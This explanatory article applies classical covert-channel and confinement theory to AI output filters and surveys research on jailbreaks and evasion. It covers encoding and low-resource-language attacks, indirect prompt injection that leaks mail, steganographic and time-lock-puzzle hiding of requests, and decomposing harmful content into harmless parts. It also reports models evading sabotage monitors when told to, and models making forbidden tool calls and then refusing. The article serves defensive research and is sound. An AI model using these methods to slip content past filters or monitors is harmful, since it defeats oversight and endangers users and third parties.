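# New AI output channels and the safety filters that do not cover them

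## Confinement, covert channels and AI output filters

An output channel of an AI system is any form or path by which the model's output reaches a person or another system. Early chatbots had only one, plain text. Current models can also generate images containing legible writing, speak, write programs, produce data files and call tools (outside software such as a browser or a mail client). Developers set policies against restricted content, such as weapons instructions, abusive material or another person's private data. They enforce these policies partly with output filters, which are separate programs or models that inspect what a model produces and can block it. Developers build each filter with a particular medium in mind. If a model gains a new medium that the filter does not cover, content that the filter would have blocked as text may get through.

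For fifty years, computer security researchers have studied confinement, the related problem of keeping a program that handles secrets from passing them to anyone not entitled to them. The field's vocabulary and some of its methods carry over to AI systems, though less neatly than the similarity between the problems suggests.

### The customer, the service and the bill

Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, gave the name "confinement" to the problem of preventing a program from leaking the data it processes. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a program, the service, owned by someone else on confidential data. The service can harm the customer in two ways. It may compute wrong answers, which the customer can at least use as evidence for a claim. Or it may leak the data to its owner, and the customer will generally never find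 out.

A service can leak a customer's data to its owner in some obvious ways. If it has a memory, it can keep the data until its owner calls it. It can also write the data to a file in the owner's directory or send it in a message to the owner's program. The bill is a subtler route, because the owner must get a copy and the service calculates the amount. Suppose the honest charge is about $105, but the customer would accept any amount from $100.00 to $110.23 as plausible. That range contains 1,024 (2¹⁰) amounts, so the choice of amount can convey ten bits to the owner, enough to identify one name in a list of a thousand. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take much more.

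Two further examples, which Lampson credited to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, need no document. Many systems prevent a program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. A service with permission only to read can therefore send a bit by opening a file or leaving it closed, and the owner's program can detect which by trying to open the same file for writing. One file carries the data bit, and two more act as clocks that keep sender and receiver in step. In the other example, the service changes the load on the machine by varying its mix of computing and disk access, and a program running alongside detects the changes in the system's speed. Other users' work makes this signal noisy, but codes from information theory can get a message through as long as the effect is not zero, though it may take a long time.

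Lampson sorted these routes into storage channels (places the service can write to and an outside program can read), legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as system load. Lampson therefore did not class the bill as a covert channel, though people now cite it as the standard example.

The first remedy is total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. Lampson dismissed this as impractical because even ordinary input and output involve a call on the supervisor, the part of the operating system that runs everything else. A weaker rule requires that any program a confined program calls be either trusted or confined as well. To prevent leaks through the bill and the system load, Lampson proposed masking, under which the customer determines what goes into the channel. Billing can work like a purchase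 order, where the customer computes the price from the vendor's published terms and the vendor accepts or refuses. For the load, the supervisor has to hold the program to the pace the customer specified, if necessary by slowing it down or generating pointless disk traffic. This can use a lot of computing resources. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative, bounding the channel's capacity, the most information it can reliably carry.

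All of this depends on knowing what the channels are, and Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Closing some channels can also open a new one. *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (Saltzer, 1975) pointed out that this can happen with a popular rule that gives each new file the classification of the most secret thing its creator has read.

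### Storage channels, timing channels and the word "covert"

The vocabulary had changed by 1983, when Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* divided channels into overt and covert ones. Overt channels use things people normally regard as containers for data, such as files, buffers and devices, while covert channels use things people do not, such as file locks, busy flags and the passing of time. Covert channels in this sense are either storage channels or timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender alters an item and the receiver detects the change. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long the receiver has to wait, and the receiver reads the delay as information.

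Kemmerer set out minimum conditions for storage and timing channels. A storage channel needs an attribute that both programs can access, a way for the sender to change it, a way for the receiver to detect the change, and a way to start and sequence the exchange. A timing channel also needs a shared attribute and a way to start and sequence the exchange, plus a clock and a sender that can vary the receiver's response time. These conditions underlie Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, a table used to find covert channels throughout a system.

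*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a US government handbook, describes a storage channel that relies on UNIX refusing to delete a directory with anything in it. A program with a high security clearance sends one bit by putting a file into a directory or taking it out. A program with a low clearance reads the bit by trying to delete the directory and checking for an error. Timing channels turned up on Multics, an early time-sharing system, where one program's waiting time could depend on another's actions. An account on Multicians, a site about the system's history, describes one that was about as fast as electronic mail for short messages. To close a related channel, the scheduler would have had to reserve processor time for the more secret programs and leave it unused when they didn't need it.

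Gligor kept the distinction between storage and timing channels for consistency with the official criteria, while conceding that in theory there is no fundamental difference. The criteria's definition of a covert channel is more important for AI. A channel is covert if it lets a program transfer information in a way that violates the system's security policy, so whether a channel is covert depends on the policy. Gligor gives the example of two programs that a strict policy forbids to communicate at all and a looser one allows to communicate in one direction. Some channels that are covert under the strict policy are authorised under the looser one.

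Some years later, Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* added a distinction more relevant here. Programs on a covert channel have no permission to communicate, whereas in what Millen called information hiding, the two parties may communicate but a censor restricts the subject, so they conceal forbidden messages in permitted content. The usual example is a picture whose lowest-order colour bits encode a message without visibly changing the image. Millen classed Lampson's legitimate channels, including the bill, as information hiding.

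Designers could rarely remove every covert channel, so the practical advice followed Lampson's fallback. Kemmerer recommended estimating how many bits per second a channel could carry and then choosing whether to block it, add noise to it or ignore it. Millen described a system with an adjustable setting that added a fixed number of milliseconds to every operating system call, so an administrator could reduce the leak as far as desired by slowing the system. Even a slow channel can leak a small, valuable secret. Millen's example was a 512-bit encryption key, which takes less than nine minutes to leak at one bit per second. Whether anyone had used such a channel in earnest remained an open question for years. As evidence that someone had, Millen cited Bob Morris, who answered "Yes" at a workshop but gave no example.

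### The layers around a current model

AI developers use more than one barrier. The innermost is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline requests for restricted content or to answer them safely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports safety scores of 0.998 out of 1 on severe biological prompts and 0.970 on dual-use ones, where the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. OpenAI trained the model separately from the external classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same cases.

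The outer layers are easiest to see around an image generator. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first checks the user's request and refuses it if it violates policy. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about content policies, examines all the text and images going into the generator, and later the finished picture before the user sees it. Afterwards, automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of biological misuse, and in some cases OpenAI suspends the account. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a newer card, for version 2.6.

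For text, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Smaller AI systems called safety classifiers detect when a user asks the Claude Fable 5 model for a biology task on the protected list, or when the model produces something harmful. They then send the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. At launch, Anthropic set the classifier to catch almost all biology queries and accepted that it would block many harmless questions. An August 2026 revision cut these diversions by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests.

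Checks on the request and on the finished picture catch many of the same violations, but each catches some that the other misses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier image generator produced 685 pictures that broke policy when tested in standard mode. The request check would have caught 529 of them and the picture check 598. Together they would have caught 658 and missed 27. OpenAI wrote the prompts to provoke violations, so these figures don't measure rates in ordinary use.

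The output check does roughly the job of the supervisor in Lampson's scheme, and account review resembles the old practice of auditing the use of channels that cannot be closed. Refusal training has no counterpart there, because Lampson wanted to confine any program, including hostile ones, and so could not count the program's good behaviour towards the guarantee. If a request looks innocent and the model complies with its harmful meaning, the output check is the last safeguard before the content reaches the reader, so it must be able to read what the model made.

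### Covert and unmonitored channels

OpenAI advertised dense text as one of the improvements in Images 2.0. Before release, it prompted the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to assess the results. The expert judged that in limited cases they were accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI then wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy and applied it to all the generator's inputs and outputs. It tested the next version on the assumption that a picture is a way of delivering text. The model had to draw its working and answers to questions from existing biology and cybersecurity tests, and graders marked only the final answer in the image. The model stayed below OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in both fields.

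Such a picture is better described as an unmonitored channel, meaning an output channel that the developer openly offers as a feature and whose content no filter reads adequately. It is not a covert channel in Lampson's or Kemmerer's sense, because it is an ordinary data object and the user asked for it to convey information. It also does not fit Millen's information hiding, because anyone who looks at it can read it. A channel stops being unmonitored if the filter's recall, the share of violating outputs it catches, becomes high enough. OpenAI tested its image monitor on 772 pictures in the biological category and reported recall and precision comparable to those of its text systems, but gave neither figure.

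Overt channels are the hard case for AI systems, so the analogy is weakest where classical theory was most confident. Kemmerer set these channels aside in a paragraph because an access control policy already governed them. In the systems Kemmerer and Gligor had in view, files and programs carry security levels, which the machine can compare without understanding the files. Restricted content in AI output has no such label. The same model, in the same conversation, may properly explain how a vaccine works but must not explain how to grow the pathogen as a weapon, and telling the two apart requires understanding the output.

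Some of the old countermeasures also don't work here. Delaying a picture by a second removes nothing from it. Scrambling the lowest-order colour bits would ruin a hidden message but leave a recipe printed in the picture legible. Restricting the form of the output, as Lampson proposed for bills, would mean removing the legible text that users want. The older practices of listing every channel before claiming to have closed them all, and asking how much each one can carry, still apply.

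### Misuse, theft and signalling

Roman Yampolskiy wrote about the "artificial intelligence confinement problem" in a 2012 article, *Leakproofing the Singularity*. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) places it among extensions of Lampson's work that restrict a single agent's capabilities and information flows. Deployed systems present at least three situations, which differ in who is trying to evade whom and what they are trying to get through.

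In **misuse**, a user wants restricted content from the model. This reverses the roles in Lampson's problem, because the developer wants the guarantee, the customer is the threat, and the secret is information held in the model. Masking is useless here, since it would give the user control of the channel. The theory of hidden signals is also of little use, because the user can ask for a picture and read it. Listing the channels still helps, and so does limiting their capacity, for a reason specific to misuse. OpenAI worries less about one harmful answer getting past one layer of safeguards, on the hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. If that is right, a channel that leaks occasionally is much less dangerous than one that leaks every time. The hypothesis looks weaker for a channel that can deliver a long, complete document in one output.

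In **theft**, an outsider wants someone else's data. Suppose a user lets an AI agent read private mail and browse the web. The agent reads a web page containing planted instructions, follows them and sends the mail to a stranger. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection (in the direct kind, the user tries to override the developer's instructions). It is the closest match to the problem Lampson described in 1973. The user is the customer, the agent is the service and the stranger takes the place of the service's owner, but the stranger did not write the service and takes it over through what it reads. Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only trusted or confined programs applies directly to the agent's tools. His requirement that a confined program keep no memory between calls also carries over, but it is awkward for agents that developers sell partly on their memory.

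Covert channels often don't matter in theft either. Gligor observed that where a program has its user's discretion to share files, a Trojan horse (a program with a hidden hostile function) can give away the user's data through legitimate requests, so analyzing covert channels would be pointless. An agent with permission to send mail has similar discretion. Training helps considerably, and on OpenAI's automated tests, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent with GPT-6 Astra. That still leaves about one failure in 480, and confinement is the study of what data can leave the system after a failure. Because a password or key is short, even a low-capacity channel can leak one, so low capacity is much less reassuring for theft than for misuse.

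In **signalling**, the model passes information to another system, perhaps a second copy of itself, without anyone having asked it to. The classical theory fits this case best because both ends are programs, they may have no permission to communicate, and locks, delays and the exact wording of a permitted message can all carry bits. Kemmerer's condition is that sender and receiver need some way to coordinate, so it matters what the two models have in common. Schroeder de Witt argues that learnt agents may share enough background knowledge to settle on conventions that an observer cannot reconstruct, and that limiting the bits they exchange therefore need not limit the harm.

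There is little evidence so far that this happens unprompted. In some of the experiments Schroeder de Witt collects, models learned simple steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary-looking text, when researchers trained them together under pressure to do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no sign of steganography in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, although the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks when researchers told it to try. The steganography result applies to the reasoning the model writes for itself before answering, not to the pictures, files and tool calls that pass from one model to another.

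## How a new skill opens a route the filter cannot read

Restricted content can get past an output filter if the model can produce it in a form that the recipient can read and the filter cannot. The form may be a whole medium, such as pictures, or a way of writing within one, such as a rare language or a code. A filter's inability to read Tajik does no harm if the model cannot write Tajik, and a recipe in a script nobody can decipher is useless. A model that learns to produce a new form can therefore open a route past the filter even if the filter has not changed.

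### The condition as a product

A simple way to put a number on an open route is to multiply three probabilities:

chance of getting through = w × r × (1 − f)

Here w is the chance that the model, when asked, writes the content correctly in the given form, r is the chance that the recipient can read it, and f is the filter's recall for that form.

In this invented example, an image generator garbles most of the text it draws, so w is 0.05. Anyone can read the text that comes out right, so r is 1. The developer built the picture filter to spot violence and nudity, and it catches only a fifth of the pictures that contain restricted text, so f is 0.2. The product is 0.05 × 1 × 0.8, or 0.04. The next version of the generator writes clearly, which raises w to 0.95 and, with the same filter, the product to 0.76. If the developer retrains the filter until f reaches 0.95, the product falls back to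 about 0.05.

Before the upgrade, about four in every hundred attempts leaked with the filter in place, and five would have leaked without it, so the filter was doing almost nothing. Leaks were rare because the generator spelled badly, though the developer might have credited the filter. The upgrade removed that protection by improving the generator's spelling.

Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if they are independent, and often they aren't. Text that a person can read easily is probably also easier for a filter to read, so recall measured on garbled pictures may understate recall on clean ones. Measured recall can also be too high. If a filter catches all restricted text in print and none in handwriting, a test with equal numbers of each gives a recall of 0.5, but recall is zero for a user who asks for handwriting. Where users can choose the form, recall on the weakest form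 matters more than the average. Users can also try repeatedly. If attempts are independent and each has a 5 percent chance of success, at least one of twenty will succeed about 64 percent of the time.

The term w also depends on both whether the model can write the content and whether it agrees to. Refusal training lowers w by making the model less likely to agree. If its refusals don't extend to a particular form, the model can therefore become riskier in that form without getting any better at writing it.

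### What a capability gain changes

A **new medium** is the most visible change, since w rises from zero in one release. It may also give access to things the model cannot put into words. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, had ChatGPT-5 draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, describe them in writing. The drawings failed about 6 percent of the points on a checklist, and the descriptions failed 45 percent. The same gap appeared when the researchers trained two small open models on 600 invented names, each paired with a synthetic portrait. The models drew the right face for a name but did barely better than guessing when asked about the face's hair or eye colour. Film posters are harmless, so this is evidence about ability only. Still, a developer who tests what a model knows by asking it questions in text may underestimate what it can draw.

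**Better fidelity in an old medium** is easier to miss because the filter nominally covers that medium already. For example, OpenAI advertised dense text in Images 2.0. A picture filter can work as designed and still miss whole pages of instructions written in the pictures.

Models learn to use new encodings as their general ability grows, often without anyone planning it. The clearest early case is in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which put 32 harmful requests to OpenAI's models in a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 understood the encoding and gave answers it was supposed to withhold to 34 percent of the requests, compared with 3 percent when the same requests came in plain English. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer here only because it mostly could not follow the encoded requests, and 91 percent of its outcomes were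 too unclear to classify.

**New destinations** change r. A stream of joint angles means nothing to most people, but a robot arm can carry it out. When programs receive a model's output, r can be close to 1 even for forms that no human reader would use. There is also less time to catch a mistake. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) points out that someone can filter or ignore harmful text, but a forbidden tool call may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs.

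**Longer outputs** raise w for content that is only useful when complete. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a procedure has 20 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time produces a sound procedure about 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, that rises to about 82 percent. Longer outputs also give the filter more to catch, but this only helps if the filter reads the whole document and judges it as a whole.

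How far f falls when the form is new has to be measured, and the results are sometimes encouraging. *OmniGuard* (2025) trained a filter on three media at a time and tested it on the fourth. The filter's average F1 score was 79.4 on the medium left out and 81.8 on those it had trained on. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For audio the two scores were almost the same, at about 65, so the filter was weak there with or without training. This filter could take in all four media, whereas one that accepts only text has zero recall on pictures until someone connects it to a program that extracts the words.

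### Why refusal training may not carry over

Wei and colleagues attribute the success of the encoded requests to **mismatched generalization**. A model first learns from an enormous and varied body of text, and it picks up encodings, languages and formats that nobody set out to teach it. Safety training comes later and uses a much smaller set of more ordinary examples. The model can therefore follow a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse one in that form.

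Wei and colleagues used this idea and a second one, that a model's training goals can conflict, to design attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Most of the simple attacks worked on fewer than half of the 32 requests, but for every request, on both models, at least one of the 28 attacks they counted succeeded. They predicted that larger models would not fix the problem and might make it worse, because the range of a model's abilities would grow faster than the range of its safety training. They could not see either company's training data, so their explanation remained a hypothesis. Developers have also done a great deal of safety training since then.

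Later researchers tested this across languages, using open models whose internal workings they could inspect. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) gave one such model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the same harmful requests in several languages. It complied with 4.9 percent of them in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 61.5 percent in Yoruba, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92.0 percent in Tajik. These figures count every answer that is not a refusal as compliance, so they don't show that the Tajik answers would have been useful to anyone.

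Ivanova also examined the model's refusal direction, a pattern in its internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Harmful and harmless requests formed fairly distinct clusters in English but almost completely overlapped in Bashkir. When Ivanova added the English pattern while the model worked in Bashkir, compliance fell from 88 to 41 percent. Apparently the model could sometimes refuse in Bashkir, but a Bashkir request did not reliably trigger a refusal. This is close to what the 2023 hypothesis would predict, although the result comes from one fairly small model.

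Refusals can also depend on particular words. Aerni and colleagues taught a small image model to link pictures of feet, their stand-in for unsafe content, with a very rare phrase. They then trained it, using text alone, to refuse requests for such pictures. It refused 89 percent of requests that used the ordinary word but only 24 percent of those that used the rare phrase, and it could still draw the pictures as well as before. The effect varied a lot between training runs. The researchers had also planted the rare phrase themselves, and a developer who knew about it could have included it in the refusal training.

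#### From words to actions

The largest gaps appear when the output is an action. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), Sun, Leet and colleagues gave seven frontier models the same five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a lit burner, and changed only how the models responded. The models refused 73 percent of requests for written instructions. In simulation, they refused 25 percent when they wrote a program to control a robot and 19 percent when they moved its grippers directly. When six of the models moved the grippers of a real robot, they refused 18 percent of 612 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

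Some of this drop comes from errors in perception. In the transcripts from the real robot, the most common failure was that the model misidentified the object and never noticed the danger. To test whether such errors explained the whole drop, the researchers gave some of the simulated robot agents a written list of the objects. On the burner task and two others, models with this list refused 172 of 210 requests to write a plan for the robot, but refused none when they controlled the grippers. Missing information therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the models had the facts in words and did not connect them with the movement. The study used only one wording for each task and few trials in each condition, and the effect was not always in the same direction. The robot agents refused most often on a task that involved stabbing a doll, which both Claude models had agreed to describe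 every time in text.

Tool calls show a similar split. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open models on matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 percent of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The requests with tools also named specific tools, so their wording differed too. In four of the five models, the refusal direction was also weaker when tools were present. Restoring the direction to its chat level prevented 13 to 90 percent of the unsafe calls, but mostly because the models stopped calling tools at all.

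A model can refuse and comply in the same exchange. Cartagena and Teixeira ran six frontier models of early 2026 through 17,420 simulated interactions and looked for cases where a model made a forbidden call and then refused in its final message. They found 219 such cases even when the models had instructions to check that each action was authorised. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases where it ended by refusing (79 percent), compared with 7.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cartagena and Teixeira could not always tell whether a call showed intent or was an exploratory step that the model later abandoned. Either way, a filter that reads only the final message would record all of these cases as safe.

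The reverse mistake is also possible. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports that 67.2 percent of the open model Mistral-7B's responses were harmful overall, even though it looked like the safest of seven models by how rarely it searched the web. It fetched a web page for only 7.8 percent of harmful requests, but it often answered from memory instead.

#### Evidence that refusals can carry over

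Refusal training sometimes extends beyond the format it used. Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text only, and harmful tool calls also fell in the three cases where the model kept using tools for legitimate requests. Some unsafe calls remained, and the researchers ran the training only once. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that a refusal direction derived from text alone made models more likely to refuse unsafe images, after a correction for the tendency of any image, safe or not, to register as something to refuse. Because those images were inputs, the result is more about what a model recognises than what it will produce.

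Training in the new form itself may work much better. *HazardArena* (2026) describes a robot-control model that was trained only on safe tasks but completed 39.6 percent of hazardous ones on a real arm. When the researchers added examples of refusal to the training, this fell to 0.4 percent, and performance on the safe tasks hardly changed. *HazardArena* warns that a low completion rate does not prove the robot understood the danger. But if results like this hold up, the main practical difficulty is that the developer has to know the form exists and train on it before users find it.

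### What theory rules out

The failures so far involve particular models and filters, and better engineering might fix them. But two groups of computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can be perfect.

#### Judging what an output means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with outputs that are programs. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, given any program P, someone can write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful exactly when P finishes. A perfect detector of harmful programs could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

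Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length. The theorem rules out a filter that blocks every harmful program and no harmless ones. A filter can still stop every harmful program by blocking any program it cannot confirm is safe, but it will then also block many harmless ones, which makes the system less useful.

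Their next result does cover outputs of limited length. Suppose a user knows a reversible way of disguising text, and the model can apply it on request. The filter checks only the output and has no information about which disguises the user can undo. If the filter permits some strings and forbids others, then for any permitted string there is a disguise that turns a forbidden string into it. The user could reverse the disguise and recover the forbidden content, so by the filter's own standard the permitted string should have been forbidden. The only consistent policies are therefore to allow everything or to allow nothing.

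In terms of the product, the recipient's private knowledge makes r high while f stays low. The proof requires a model that can carry out any disguise the user describes, which the models of 2023 could not do reliably. Current models, which can run code, come much closer. The proof also uses a very strict standard that counts an output as forbidden if it could be a disguised version of something forbidden. The strict result does not extend to filters that read both the request and the answer.

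#### Harmless pieces

The third argument from Glukhov and colleagues is that users can get harmful output without disguising it, because many harmful things consist of parts that are harmless on their own. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, contains routines for finding and encrypting files, as does ordinary backup software. A user can ask for the parts in separate conversations and combine them afterwards, so the filter can classify each part correctly and still fail to stop the harmful whole. Even a system that can give only two different replies can leak a document one bit at a time, much as Lampson's service could leak a name through the amount of a bill.

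The attack requires the user to know which parts are needed and how they fit together. At the extreme, every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but anyone who knew how to order them would already have the text. The danger therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in getting the parts and how much in assembling them. For a novice, most of it may lie in the assembly, which offers some protection. That protection weakens when a program combines the pieces automatically, or when the model will also explain how to assemble them.

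#### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their results on cryptography. Their main result concerns filters on the user's request, which in practice have to use much less compute than the model. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, predictable time to solve.

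In a standard puzzle, the solver must compute x raised to the power 2ᵗ, modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. For someone who knows only n, the best known approach is to start with x and square t times in a row. Extra processors don't help because each squaring needs the previous result. The puzzle's maker knows p and q, so they can first reduce the exponent 2ᵗ modulo (p − 1)(q − 1), and the rest takes very little work. The maker sets how long everyone else must spend on the puzzle by choosing t.

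In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request and uses the solution of such a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker then takes a program that generates innocent requests and substitutes these bits for the random ones it normally uses to choose each word. The resulting text reads like any other innocent request. A model built for the purpose recovers the bits from the words, takes the time to solve the puzzle, decrypts the hidden request and answers it. A filter that runs for much less time than the model cannot distinguish this request from a real innocent one.

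The theorem shows that such a model exists. No one trains a model to search its users' requests for puzzles, and Ball and colleagues concede that the behaviour may be "contrived", but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have a record of turning into real attacks. The result applies only to filters on requests. In the construction, the model answers the hidden request openly, so an output filter that can read plain text might still stop the answer.

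Ball and colleagues' result on output filters is stronger in one respect, because it holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model. For any model, they construct a second one that produces some harmful outputs, but no efficient filter can tell its outputs from the first model's. The harmful content is again hidden in a time-lock puzzle, and this one takes far too long for any practical filter to solve. A human reader couldn't solve it either without the shortcut, so r would be close to zero for misuse, where somebody has to read the content to use it. The theorem better fits the worry that an output could have bad consequences nobody can foresee and do damage when people act on it. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer.

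### Worst cases and working filters

These theorems all concern the worst case. They show that for any filter of a certain kind, some input, output or model will defeat it, but not how often that happens in use. Perfect malware detection is impossible for the same reason as perfect detection of harmful programs, but people still run antivirus software because it stops a lot of malware. A filter's recall could be 0.95 or 0.2 without contradicting any of these results, so it has to be measured.

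Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) try to connect the theory with measurement in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They put several kinds of filter around current models and gradually allowed each filter more queries. For every model and filter they tried, the rate of harmful output fell at first and then levelled off above zero. They take this as a sign of an inherent floor below which filtering cannot reduce the rate. This is weak evidence, because the filters and the test for harmful output both relied largely on keywords, so the floor may be due more to the use of keywords than to filtering itself.

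The more important reply is that a filter can itself be a strong model. In 2023, Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they guard. A filter too weak to decode a form cannot flag content in that form. The theorem about requests also no longer applies if the filter can use as much computing time as the model. OpenAI's image monitor is a step in this direction.

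Ball and colleagues anticipate the proposal to make the filter as capable as the model. They object that if such a filter were trustworthy, the developer could discard the model and use the filter instead, and if it weren't, someone would have to align it too. The objection has some force when the goal is a guarantee against a hostile model. It has less for everyday misuse, where the filter's job is much narrower than the model's. The filter doesn't need to be able to invent a synthesis route to recognise one, and because it returns only a verdict, it has far fewer ways to do harm.

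For many new forms, the filter may not need to be as capable as the model. Software could read printed text in images decades before any model could draw a legible paragraph. Speech recognition is also an old technology, and a program written for a standard encoding can decode it instantly. In such cases f is low because nobody has connected the decoding software to the filter, and no theorem rules this out.

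## Generated images and speech

Developers built the first image filters to detect scenes of nudity and violence, when image generators could hardly spell. Generators have since become better at spelling. Many of the open ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. A text encoder guides this process by turning the user's request into numbers. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, attribute much of the improvement in spelling to better encoders, including large language models. They then tested whether existing filters and safety methods worked on words in images.

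### Offensive words in pictures

Their benchmark, ToxicBench, consists of prompts for pictures with an offensive word written in them, such as an insult or a slur, and measures of text and picture quality. The researchers gave the prompts to five open generators and ran three detectors on the results. The Multiheaded Detector and the Stable Diffusion filter both check for unsafe scenes, the latter using CLIP, a model that links pictures with descriptions. For the third detector, the researchers combined optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from a picture, with Detoxify, which scores text for toxicity. The table gives the percentage of pictures each detector flagged.

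| Generator | Multiheaded Detector | Stable Diffusion filter | OCR and Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16.24 | 46.45 | 90.83 |
| SD3 | 13.95 | 33.18 | 76.43 |
| Infinity | 9.67 | 31.23 | 64.78 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.40 | 34.32 | 60.64 |
| SDXL | 6.63 | 27.45 | 49.66 |

Detoxify flagged all the offensive words when it read them in the prompts. Its misses in the last column therefore come from changes to the words as they were rendered in the image and extracted from it, not from gaps in its vocabulary. The Stable Diffusion filter did surprisingly well for a program not trained to read. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to CLIP, which can associate some of an image's content, including writing, with a meaning.

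Of the five generators, FLUX rendered text most accurately, and its text was the easiest to extract with OCR. A small spelling error or smudged letter is enough to make Detoxify miss an insult that a person still recognises at once. Clear text removes this advantage of the human reader. In the previous section's product, w and f rise together, so a better generator doesn't necessarily leak more insults if the filter can read text in images.

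However, the last column probably understates what OCR can do. The percentages cover all the pictures, and a weak generator such as SDXL must have garbled some words so badly that nobody could read them, so missing those does no harm. If people could read half of the SDXL pictures that the detector missed, about 25 percent of SDXL's output would be a real leak, compared with about 9 percent for FLUX. If they could read only a tenth, the SDXL figure would be 5 percent, and FLUX would leak more. Settling this would require counting how many of the missed pictures people can read.

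Better OCR would not catch every offensive image, because some phrases are offensive only in combination with a picture. The paper's example is "yellow fever", which names a disease in a hospital scene but can become a sexual remark about an ethnic group when it appears beside certain people. To tell these uses apart, a filter has to check the words and the scene together, not just the prompt or the extracted words. Filters also add delay and sometimes block harmless requests, and a user who runs an open model on their own computer can leave them out.

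### Training the words out of the model

For open models, the safeguard has to be in the model itself. Kumar and colleagues tried three existing methods. AURA, which comes from work on language models, finds the artificial neurons that are active when a model produces toxic text and dampens them. Safe-CLIP retrains the text encoder so that unsafe requests have nearly the same effect as safe ones. ESD retrains the generator to steer away from an unwanted concept.

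A good method would garble or replace offensive words and leave harmless ones alone. The researchers scored how far the text in the picture departed from the text in the prompt, with and without each method. AURA raised the score by 2.56 for offensive words and by 2.20 for harmless ones. Safe-CLIP raised it by 2.77 and 2.75, so it damaged harmless words almost exactly as much as offensive ones. Safe-CLIP also reduced the quality of harmless pictures more than the other methods did.

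ESD seemed to offer a better balance, but it doesn't work with SD3, so Kumar and colleagues had to test it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a much older model. That model could hardly write a coherent word with or without ESD. The apparent success may therefore reflect the model's poor writing, and the researchers doubt that it would carry over to better models.

The damage probably occurs because a generator uses the same ability to spell every word. Methods designed to suppress a kind of scene, or a tone in written prose, have no obvious way to target one word without affecting others, so they weaken spelling as a whole.

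*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a remedy. In the version that appeared at the AAAI conference, the researchers trained the model on pairs of pictures that are identical except for one word, which is offensive in the first picture and harmless in the second. They changed only the layers that produce text. The resulting model avoided harmful text while keeping harmless text and overall picture quality. An earlier version of the work instead retrained the CLIP text encoder on word pairs, but that approach does not transfer directly to newer generators that lack such an encoder, like Infinity.

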